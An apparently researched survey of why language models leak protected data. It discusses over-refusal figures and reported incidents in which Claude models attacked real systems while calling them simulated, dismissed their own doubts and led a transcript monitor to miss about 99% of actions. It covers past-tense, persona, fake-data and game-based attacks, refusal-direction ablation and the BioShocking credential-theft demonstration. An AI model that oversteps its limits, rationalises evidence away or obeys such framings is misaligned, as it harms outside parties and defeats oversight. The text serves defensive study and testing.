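| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

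Allowing twenty tries inflates any success rate, so the fairest comparison is between GPT-4o's 57% on the first try and 1% for a direct request. GPT-4o's success rate also depended on the judge, falling from 88% to 65% when Llama-3 70B was used.

Developers trained R2D2, a research model, to resist GCG, the strings of optimised near-gibberish that also appeared in PasswordEval. That training did little against requests reworded in the past tense. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering, came with an input filter that blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

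A question about history is not quite the same request, however. People have good reasons to ask how something was done, and many of the o1 models' answers were too general to help an attacker much. The future-tense results also show that some rewordings work better than others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons for the difference. The training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or models may treat historical questions as more benign, which would be a mistake in these cases.

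Past-tense requests may get past a model's refusals because its refusal training didn't cover them. Researchers tested this explanation by adding past-tense examples, paired with refusals, to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training. When these made up 5% of the added data, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 74% to zero, though over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. The model could evidently refuse such requests once its training included them.

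A year later, the weakness was smaller but still present. OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust, though past-tense rewording worked best on them. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often failed. Older role-play prompts had largely stopped working on the two Claude models. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense rewording still worked on newer image generators.

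Evidence on 2026 chat models is limited but consistent with this. *ADVERSA* (2026) used another model as the attacker and ran five conversations with each target. Claude Opus 4.6 complied fully with the attacker's first message in two of its five conversations, once when the attacker presented the request as graduate research and once as network testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in one, also with an academic framing. GPT-5.2 refused a first message and then complied with a second. Five conversations per model are far too few to rank the models, particularly since the attacking model refused to continue in three of Gemini's turns, but they do show that framing alone can still be enough to get a model to comply.

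### Refusal inside the model

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in every layer. A list of several thousand numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions, and a direction in that space is one way of moving the point.

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found a direction in a model's activations that controls refusals. They averaged the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction *r*. At this stage they had only a correlation, since the averages could differ for many reasons, such as the vocabulary of the requests.

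To test whether the direction *r* causes refusal, researchers edited the activations while the models were running. They replaced an activation *h* with *h* − (*r̂* · *h*)*r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. This removes the part of *h* that lies along *r*. The chat models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after this edit they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. When the researchers added *r* instead, the models refused harmless requests.

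Someone chatting with the phone company's assistant can't edit its activations, but the experiment suggests that a refusal depends on a fairly simple internal signal, and that a request that doesn't trigger it is likely to get an answer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models use the same refusal direction across languages. If so, when a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Khmer, the Khmer version probably failed to trigger a mechanism that the model has in both languages.

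The claim that there is just one refusal direction now looks too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculates directions for several kinds of request and examines how much they overlap. Its researchers use similar edits but don't claim that these show how the model comes to refuse.

### Judging harm and refusing

A model could answer a harmful request because it failed to recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm and answered anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by reading the model's activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after fixed markers that end the user's turn.

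At the first position, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the second, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. So the activations first reflected whether the request was harmful, and slightly later whether the model would refuse. This is a correlation, but the researchers had also noticed that deleting the fixed markers made models refuse harmful requests much less often, which is causal evidence that refusals partly form at those markers.

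To test whether the harm signal affects the model's judgment of harm, the researchers followed each harmless request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

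Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, their post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "No" is also a negative word, and the refusal direction may just make negative words more likely. The researchers replied that the direction does mostly carry the signal for producing such words. That makes the "No" answers hard to interpret but doesn't affect the finding that the harm direction produced "Certainly".

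Their work suggested that a monitor might read the harm signal and catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. On harmful requests that used persuasion against Qwen2, their monitor was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But a later paper, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), compared 38 ways of detecting harm, and every one that outperformed the model's own refusals also tracked the model's decision. Each of three models answered between 366 and 568 persuasive harmful requests that both kinds of monitor missed.

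*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) also found that the harm and refusal signals tend to rise and fall together. In one group of requests, the refusal signal crossed the alarm threshold for 94% of those the model refused and 27% of those it answered. A harm reading can also be misleading, because the direction used to measure harm may pick up surface vocabulary instead of meaning, as *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns. The two signals are therefore best described as partly separate, and the gap between them is too small to rely on for security.

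Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, blocked refusals in another way, by adding a direction for a compliant persona to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Removing that direction in the late layers restored normal refusals, while removing a random direction did not. They infer that the model still computed the refusal but no longer expressed it. Because they edited the activations of a small model directly, the experiment doesn't show that a user could suppress refusals with a role-play prompt.

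### The first words of an answer

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a response that starts with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that starts with agreement will probably comply. Safety training can therefore achieve a lot by changing only the first few words of a response, a shortcut that researchers call shallow safety alignment. Wei and colleagues' experiment with the enthusiastic opening tests this idea causally, since only the requested opening differed between the main condition and its control.

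*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they have to answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam. One plausible reason is that a single letter leaves no room for the words that usually open a refusal. The exam format may also make a dangerous question look routine.

Refusals appear concentrated in the first words of a response partly because of how researchers measure them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, for example, scores the probability that the first token is a typical refusal word, so it can't detect later refusals. Starting with a refusal also doesn't guarantee a safe response. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes role-play attacks in which a model starts to refuse and then returns to the harmful answer.

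This matters more for a protected value than for most harmful content, because protecting a phone number means keeping it out of everything the model writes, including its refusals. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 held a password, identified a request as an attempt to trick it and reasoned that it should not reveal the password. Its answer then explained that the user's message did not match the password, and included the password itself. Some refusals in Lee and Lee's test also quoted the protected value.

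### Who is speaking

Ranking the operator's rule above the user's request works only if the model can identify the source of each part of the context. Chat software labels each part with its source, but the labels help only if the model uses them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models identify the source of a text by its label. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on identical passages under different labels, so the probes could learn only how the label affected the activations. They then took text written in the style of a user and labelled it as the output of a tool. In four models, the style outweighed the label, and the probes still gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

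To test the effect of style directly, researchers took attack text that imitated a more trusted source and had another model rephrase it to remove the imitation but keep the argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Because the argument stayed the same, the drop shows that much of the attack's success came from how the text sounded.

A separate experiment varied the text around a fixed command that told an agent to send a file to an outsider. The command succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored it as least like user text and 70% when they scored it as most like user text. Plain statements about who was speaking also raised these scores. The surrounding texts may have differed in other ways, so this result is closer to a correlation. The probes covered only mid-sized models, and larger models may track the labels better.

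Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks and do not reliably track where text came from. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, involving a message's source instead of its subject. At the phone company, the model might give a stranger's message too much weight because it reads like an internal note, even though the software has labelled it correctly.

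### Why private data is a special case

Instructions for building a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, and the request usually contains some sign of the danger. A customer's phone number is harmless in itself, and the assistant should give it to the customer but not to a stranger, even though both can ask for it in exactly the same words.

Whether the model should refuse depends on who is asking, what they want the number for and which rule applies. The operator can supply the rule. But if the software hasn't checked the user's identity, the model's only information about the person and the purpose is what the user types.

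An attacker who wants bomb instructions has to disguise the harm or get the model to overlook it, but one who wants a phone number only has to supply a false fact, such as that the account is a dummy or that the caller is the customer. If that were true, disclosure would be fine, so a model that believes the claim can apply its rule perfectly and still leak the number. A better harm detector wouldn't help much, because the request describes nothing harmful.

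There is little reason to assume that results on harmful content predict results on personal data. Wei and colleagues ran a very small test of this, with two requests for personal information that a model might have memorised. GPT-4 disclosed some when asked directly but none under four popular role-play prompts, one of which had worked on 75% of the harmful requests. Claude v1.3 refused the direct requests but disclosed some information under ten of the other techniques. Two requests can't establish a pattern, and memorised data differs from a record in the model's context, but a ranking of attacks based on harmful content would have been badly wrong here.

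### Do refusals stay stable when the role changes?

Some recent evidence suggests that refusals depend much less on framing than the older studies imply. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, including whether a different system prompt would change a refusal. They paired harmful and benign requests with system prompts that gave the user a role, such as a helper at a children's homework club or a teacher preparing health material for adults.

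They report that refusal was "highly stable across system prompts" and that so few responses changed to a refusal that the model never learned to predict such a change. They attribute this stability to safety training, which tends to make a model refuse almost every adversarial request whatever the system prompt contains.

This was a side remark about one small model, Qwen3-8B, in a paper on another subject. The researchers were not looking for the most effective role, but an attacker would be. Other requests give different results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models, including one about dividing rewards between social groups. Giving the model either of two personas sharply reduced refusals on that task. The task was socially sensitive rather than plainly harmful, so the model's tendency to refuse may have been weaker to begin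 with.

The stability finding probably applies to some protected values and not to others. A master password that no user may ever see is much like a bomb recipe, because a model should always refuse to reveal either. A model can learn to ignore any story a user tells to get the password, and the fifty models that never revealed Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' secret code were following this kind of rule.

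Whether an assistant should disclose a customer's phone number depends on the user's role. If the operator's system prompt states that the software has verified the customer, the assistant should disclose the number. Refusing anyway would be over-refusal, as many of GPT-4o's refusals were in PasswordEval. The assistant has to respond to real differences in authority and ignore invented ones, but the two can look identical within a chat.

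A direct test of whether the finding carries over would keep one record and one disclosure rule fixed and vary only the role, stating it in the system prompt in some runs and in the user's message in others. Ideally, the model would disclose the record when the operator vouches for the user and withhold it when only the user does.

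## When the model is told that the data is fake

The argument behind a fake-data claim, such as the stranger's story about a dummy account at the phone company, is short:

1. The rule protects real customers' data.
2. This number does not belong to a real customer.
3. So the rule does not apply to this number.

If an account really is fake, a model that declines to share its data is over-refusing. Being told that an account is fake is not unusual, since developers routinely test assistants on invented accounts.

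The second premise is the weak point because the assistant can't tell whether a number is fake by looking at it. People who make test data usually want it to look real. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues illustrate this with the random 16-character code from their 2026 test, which a system prompt could present without explanation, as an API key, as the login to a customer database or as patient records. The model can judge how much a leak would matter only from the surrounding text.

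Models can also protect fake data as if it were real. Liu, Cao and colleagues (*Topology Matters*, 2025) studied groups of AI agents in which one agent held an invented document and another tried to extract the personal details in it. With Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, dates and times leaked most often, while identifiers such as social security and credit card numbers almost never did. All of these details were fake, so the difference probably came from the kind of information they appeared to be.

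Better evidence that the data is fake would have to come from something the user can't write, such as a flag that the company's database attaches to dummy accounts. Even then, the model has to tell which text came from the database and which came from the user, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge this by the text's style.

The company could change the rule to cover every number in the account database, real or fake. It would then no longer matter whether the stranger was telling the truth about the data being fake. But the model would also refuse the company's own testers, and the rule would still work only if the model followed it.

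Even when data really is synthetic, disclosing it can still be unsafe, and the label "synthetic" doesn't show which risks remain. *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that synthetic data can reduce risk in different ways, for example by breaking the one-to-one link between records and people or by altering the data's overall statistics.

### What researchers have measured

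An experiment could measure the effect of a fake-data claim by adding or removing only that claim and counting disclosures. Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no such experiment. One may exist, but buyers have no published leak rate for fake-data claims to rely on.

PasswordEval's template called the question fictional but also made other claims, any of which could have caused the leaks. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues never told the models whether their code was real or fake, and they left the effect of a secret's meaning to later work.

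In one version of their experiment, Liu and colleagues openly instructed the attacking agent to extract private information and added that none of it was real. In pilot runs, the model playing the attacker often refused anyway, so the researchers switched to subtler instructions. The fake-data label evidently didn't guarantee cooperation. But the researchers gave it to the agent seeking the data, not the one holding it, and they didn't report a comparison with the same instructions without the label.

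The nearest controlled result concerns a different claim, that the environment is confidential. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that represented an inventor and had to decide how much of the invention to reveal. Telling the agents this raised the average disclosure score by 47%, from about 0.30 to 0.44. A report that a security check had passed added only another 5%, while a report of a failed check cut the score sharply. All the tests ran in an ordinary environment without the claimed protection, so the assurances were untrue, and the models had only the prompt to go by.

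An unverified sentence can therefore change how much a model discloses. But the 47% figure can't be used as an estimate for fake-data claims, because an inventor's agent has good reason to share more in a secure setting, while the phone company's assistant never has a reason to share a customer's number with a stranger.

The phone company could run the missing experiment itself. It would plant one invented number and send the same unauthorised request in three versions: one with nothing added, one with a sentence saying the account is a dummy, and one with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The company could use the third version to check whether any extra text has the same effect. In a fourth set of runs, it could move the claim from the user's message to the system prompt.

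The claim is true in this test, because the planted number really is fake. The tester should still count it as a leak if the assistant discloses the number to the stranger, since the assistant cannot verify that it is fake. A model that identifies a conversation as a possible test may also behave differently from one handling a real customer. The same problem complicates the best evidence on what models do when they treat something real as fake.

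### The simulation incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. The evaluators told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

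In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning generally described the internet around it as simulated.

Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies were asked a direct question and the original model was not. Still, a gap this large suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but interpreted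 it differently because of its context.

Anthropic tested whether clearer evidence would have changed the model's behaviour by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

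Mythos 5's stated doubts were also unstable. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. When the model had admitted some possibility of real harm, the same kind of question led it to insist in 56% of cases that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases.

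A second, unreleased research model of similar ability tested whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was an elaborate copy. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. This fell to zero when a statement that the internet was simulated was inserted into its reasoning, and rose to 100% when the statement said the internet was real. With a neutral statement, the figure was 14%. This is fairly direct evidence that a belief about reality can change what a model does, although the researchers had to write the belief into its reasoning.

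A belief that the environment was simulated doesn't explain the other two incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When given further evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without that evidence. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a forceful note in the user's turn cut it to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise, but never described them as simulated in its reasoning.

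In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their beliefs. The same caution applies to an assistant that explains a leak by saying it thought the account was fake.

Anthropic suggests that models might accept false claims that a situation isn't real partly because many of their training environments are simulations, so they may lean towards that conclusion when the evidence is unclear. If so, a stranger's claim that the data is only test data would reinforce an existing tendency, but no experiment has confirmed this for data disclosure.

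In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was fake. It was fake, so the test can't show how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a fake one.

These incidents show that a model can hold on to a false claim that something isn't real, even after seeing evidence against it. They don't measure how often a model would leak a customer's number. The false statement came from the evaluators' instructions, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's message. The models also had a task to finish, sometimes worked on it for more than a day, and lacked the cyber safeguards that protect the released versions. A support assistant answering a short question has less reason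 to explain evidence away.

Anthropic tested a monitoring system, built on another model, that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A second model that filters the answers of the phone company's assistant could be misled in the same way if it reads the story about a dummy account.

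### Acting on a small chance that the data is real

An assistant that can't verify the claim might still estimate how likely it is to be true. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the account is real. A leak would do the company 1,000 units of harm, and a needless refusal would do 10.

If the assistant discloses the number, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If it refuses, the expected loss is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, because refusing is needless only when the account is fake. Refusing is therefore better, even though the stranger's claim is 98% likely to be true.

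Disclosing and refusing have equal expected harm when *p* × 1,000 = (1 − *p*) × 10, where *p* is the chance that the account is real. That gives *p* = 10/1,010, or about 1%. Below that, disclosing has the lower expected harm. The threshold depends on the invented harm values. If a needless refusal had a value of 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 9%.

An attacker can lower the assistant's 2% estimate by mentioning a test project, using the vocabulary of the company's engineers or describing the account in a way that makes it sound artificial. If the estimate falls to 0.5%, the expected harm is 5 for disclosure and 9.95 for refusal, so giving out the number becomes the better choice under this calculation, even though leaking a real customer's number would be just as harmful as before. Mythos 5's estimate fell from 5% to 1–2% after a single question, so a threshold near 1% leaves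 little room for error.

The strength of the claim as evidence also depends on how often attackers make it. Suppose that one in 200 requests on the live system concerns a dummy account and half of these mention that the account is a dummy, while one in 1,000 requests about real accounts makes the same claim. Then about 28% of all requests with the claim concern real customers. If attackers learn that the claim works, and one in 100 requests about real accounts starts to include it, the figure rises to 80%, even though the assistant sees the same sentence as before.

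The company could estimate these shares from its logs, but the assistant can't work them out from one conversation. Even at 28%, the expected loss from disclosing would be about 285, compared with about 7 from refusing. A figure as low as 2% would need much better evidence than a stranger's unverified claim.

### Telling a leak from a fabrication

People who examine the assistant's answers can also struggle to tell real data from fake, because a language model can invent a convincing customer record with a name, a number and an account history. A tester may report an invented record as a leak, or an investigator may dismiss a real leak as an invention.

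*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, describes a case that raised this question. Uzonyi was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it produced what looked like another person's medical information. Reviewers closed his first report as not reproducible. They later reopened it, saying a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which occurred only in narrow conditions. OpenAI fixed the issue and paid him $2,000, and the report received P1, Bugcrowd's highest priority rating.

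The report contradicts itself on the most important point, whether OpenAI confirmed that the data was real. According to the abstract, OpenAI confirmed that the data was authentic and belonged to another user. According to a later passage, OpenAI did not confirm this, or even that the output contained personal or health information. The later passage fits the message from OpenAI's reviewer, which mentions only output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The case is good evidence of a technical flaw, but it doesn't establish whether the medical record was real.

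It isn't an example of a failed refusal, either. The title attributes it to prompt injection, but Uzonyi says he made no attack and the label was a mistake. He suspects the software mixed up different users' data, but he couldn't check because he had no access to OpenAI's systems.

Uzonyi argues that the company should check its internal records before closing a report that contains specific, consistent personal details. That is sensible, because ignoring a breach would do much more harm than an unnecessary check. But such details are weak evidence that a record is real, since models are good at inventing them.

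Asking the model whether data is real doesn't reliably settle the question. *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination*, a security practitioner's account of testing an app that combines several models, describes output that looked like passwords and API keys. One model labelled some of it real and listed the files it supposedly came from, while another labelled it synthetic. A later answer retracted the first claim and stated that the files did not exist. Yet the app had shown accurate details of the tester's career, apparently from his account's memory, so real and invented material appeared in the same session.

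Matching results from different attacks, like the two copies of Bing's system prompt in 2023, are somewhat better evidence. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) used this idea to train a separate model on 16,000 extracted texts to estimate how much of each was genuine. *Just Ask* (2026) also relied on consistency. One of its results could be checked against the system prompt that xAI had published for its model Grok, and the extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning.

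An approximate answer may be good enough for a page of instructions, but a phone number with one wrong digit is a different number. Consistent answers can also mislead, because a model may repeat the same invention or, as with the "grandmother" keys, the same public text.

A leak is much easier to confirm with a planted value. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 16 letters and digits, so a model that outputs the right one has not guessed it. Even for an invented phone number with seven random digits, a single guess still has only a one in ten million chance of being right. If the planted number appears, the tester should record a leak, even if the assistant calls it a made-up example.

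If the assistant gives a different number, the tester should check whether it belongs to a real customer. A match on the number alone is weak evidence of a leak, because if the company has a million customers whose numbers differ only in the last seven digits, one random guess in ten will belong to somebody. A number given with the right customer's name is much stronger evidence, unless both were already public. To investigate a suspected leak in live use, where nobody planted a value in advance, the company needs logs showing which records entered the assistant's context.

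## Role-play and games that seem to permit disclosure

Role-play seems to change the rules the model follows, whereas a claim that the data is fake changes whether the model treats the record as real. The attacker can use a character, a story or a game, and each appears to replace a different rule.

The stranger asks the phone company's assistant to play a character who would give out the customer's number, such as a careless clerk. The question of what the clerk would say then seems to replace the rule about what the assistant may reveal. The clerk is fictional, but the customer's real record is in the assistant's context. If the clerk's line includes the number from that record, the stranger can call it.

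The stranger can ask for a story in which an employee reads a customer's number aloud. The task then seems to be to write a complete and believable scene. A made-up number would suit the plot as well as a real one, so the model can tell the story without leaking anything, and a tester has to check whether the number is real. When a version of the "grandmother" trick for getting Windows 7 keys circulated in 2025, Windows Central reported that several users had found the keys useless.

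In a game, the stranger sets rules under which disclosing the real number from the company's database wins or ends a round, so refusing looks like cheating. *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a guessing game in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave out valid Windows product keys. TechSpot reported that one of the keys was in use at the bank Wells Fargo. The attackers had also disguised the sensitive words, so the game may not be the only reason the attack worked.

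The three framings often appear together, and models may not fully distinguish them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines features inside a model that shift it between its normal voice and a role-played one, and suggests that playing a character uses some of the same mechanisms as telling a story.

Deniz and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on private data, keeping the record fixed and changing only the framing across six tasks. None of the tasks involved a character, a story or a game, so the evidence on role-play comes from a security company's demonstration, studies of harmful requests and a simulation of people with secrets.

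### BioShocking

An AI browser is an agent that clicks and types for its user, with access to every site where the user is logged in. In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack on these browsers. It named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is brainwashed into accepting a false reality. The attack worked on five browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

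The attack starts when a user asks the browser's agent to solve a puzzle on a web page that the attacker controls. The puzzle accepts only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent works this out, the last step tells it to open another page and copy some text. That page redirects to the user's work account on GitHub, a site for storing code, where the agent finds login credentials and submits them as its final answer. All six agents finished the game, and none flagged the theft. LayerX used a plain text file in a test environment, so the attack exposed no real credentials.

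The user here is innocent and entitled to see the credentials, unlike the stranger at the phone company. The agent's mistake was to pass the credentials to the web page.

LayerX says the game persuades an agent that it has left the real world, so the agent applies the game's logic instead of its safety rules. The demonstration doesn't establish this, because LayerX reports no test of a direct request to leak credentials, which it says an AI should refuse. Agents might have copied the credentials from a page with no puzzle at all, in which case this was ordinary prompt injection presented as a game. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* leans towards that explanation, tracing the problem to agents receiving web pages and user instructions as one stream of text. The redirect may also have mattered, since an agent that had agreed to open the next page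 of a game might not have registered that it was now in a private account.

Two more tests would help separate these explanations. One would put the same copying instruction on a plain page, and the other would use the same puzzle but make the correct answers win. If leaks were common only with the wrong-answer puzzle, LayerX's account would look much stronger.

LayerX also reports no repeated trials and doesn't say how many attempts failed, so its result shows that the attack was possible on all six products but doesn't establish a leak rate for any of them. If each agent had leaked on its first and only attempt, six successes out of six would put the average success rate above about 61% with 95% confidence, because 0.61⁶ is roughly 0.05. That bound would not be valid if LayerX adjusted the attack until it worked, as people who build demonstrations usually do.

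LayerX told Perplexity about the problem on 20 October 2025, OpenAI, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October, and Anthropic on 26 January 2026. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the flaw, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the other three never replied. Mascellino (2026) repeated this list in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and said the magazine had contacted the vendors, but the article printed no replies.

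The Next Web concluded that most of the browsers may still be vulnerable. That is possible, but LayerX gives no date for a retest, and its first reports to vendors were about eight months old at publication. LayerX, which CyberScoop describes as a browser security firm, also benefits when companies worry about AI browsers. The finding shouldn't be dismissed for that, but it would be better if someone else ran the missing controls. LayerX's first recommendation is to ask the user to confirm before an agent reads from a logged-in account, which would help whichever explanation is right.

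### Complying in character

Character attacks have a longer research record, nearly all of it on harmful requests. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots long biographies of villainous characters and then questioned them in role. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave dangerous information on 38 of 40 questions, and in later tests GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on all 40, though all three models are now old. An earlier persona attack that used much less detailed characters no longer worked when they tried to reproduce it.

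*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) investigates what goes wrong. The researchers matched each of 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels from hero to villain, with five harmful tasks. A language model then rewrote each task as a scene that suited the character, keeping the harmful goal. The researchers ran the resulting 400 cases on eight models and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer complied.

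| Model | No role | Hero | Flawed but good | Self-serving | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 76.5% |
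| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

The effect of role-play depended on the character. Playing a hero made seven of the eight models comply less often than they did with no role. Compliance rose sharply between the flawed but good characters and the self-serving ones, who break rules for personal gain without being especially cruel. A careless or corrupt clerk would belong in that group.

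The tasks came from a collection of persuasive prompts that use tactics such as appeals to authority, so even those in the no-role column are not direct requests. This probably explains why some of that column's figures are so high.

Differences in task difficulty don't explain the gap in compliance between hero and villain roles. Without a role, Qwen3-32B complied with 60% of the tasks given to each group. When the researchers swapped the tasks, the model complied with 59% of either set when playing villains. When playing heroes, it complied with 27% of the heroes' own tasks and 18% of the villains'.

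Qin and colleagues also tested the characters on the original tasks, before they were rewritten as scenes, which partly separates the effect of the character from that of the story. Qwen3-32B's compliance was already 89.9% with the villain alone, and it was 86.0% with the scene added. Adding the scene raised compliance from 3.0% to 40.0% for CoSER-8B, a model built for role-play, and from 35.9% to 57.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. Depending on the model, a tester who tried only one framing could therefore miss most of the problem.

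Four of the models showed their reasoning, which a judge checked for whether the model recognised the request as harmful and what excuse it gave. The types of excuse come from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of how people talk themselves into doing harm. Qin and colleagues adapted his term "moral justification" to mean arguing that the model has to comply to stay true to the character.

| Model playing villains | Recognised the risk | Moral justification | Dismissed the harm as fictional | Complied |
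|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 8.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 3.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Qwen3-32B recognised the risk in 66% of cases and complied in 86%, so it must have done both in at least 52%. The same calculation gives at least 47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28% for Qwen3-8B. The models therefore often complied despite recognising the risk, although failure to recognise it could still account for a good share of the cases.

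The paper's introduction reports moral justification in 92% of successful villain attacks. That matches Qwen3-32B's row, but the average over the four models is 73%. The percentages also seem to cover all villain cases, not just the successful ones. GPT-OSS-20B's figure is 17.2%, which can't be a fraction of the roughly four cases in which it complied. That model evidently gave a moral justification several times and still refused.

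In fiction, the judge found the argument that nothing in the story is real in at most 8% of cases. This low rate is more surprising, because one might expect role-play to work much like the claim that the data is fake. These models' arguments were mostly based on loyalty to the role, so telling a model that fictional requests can have real consequences might address the less common excuse.

It is unclear whether the excuse causes the compliance. A judge that saw only the reasoning predicted with 93.5% accuracy whether the model would comply, so the reasoning and the answer usually agree. But a model could produce reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached, and Qin and colleagues treat the reasoning as a proxy. As a defence, they used the finding to train a model to reject the excuse while staying in character.

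None of the 400 cases tested whether a model protects a record in its context. Explaining a crime fits a villain's role, but a clerk character has no strong dramatic reason to read out one particular phone number correctly.

### The assistant axis

Training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant. If role-play works by moving the model away from that character, the movement should be measurable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured it in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

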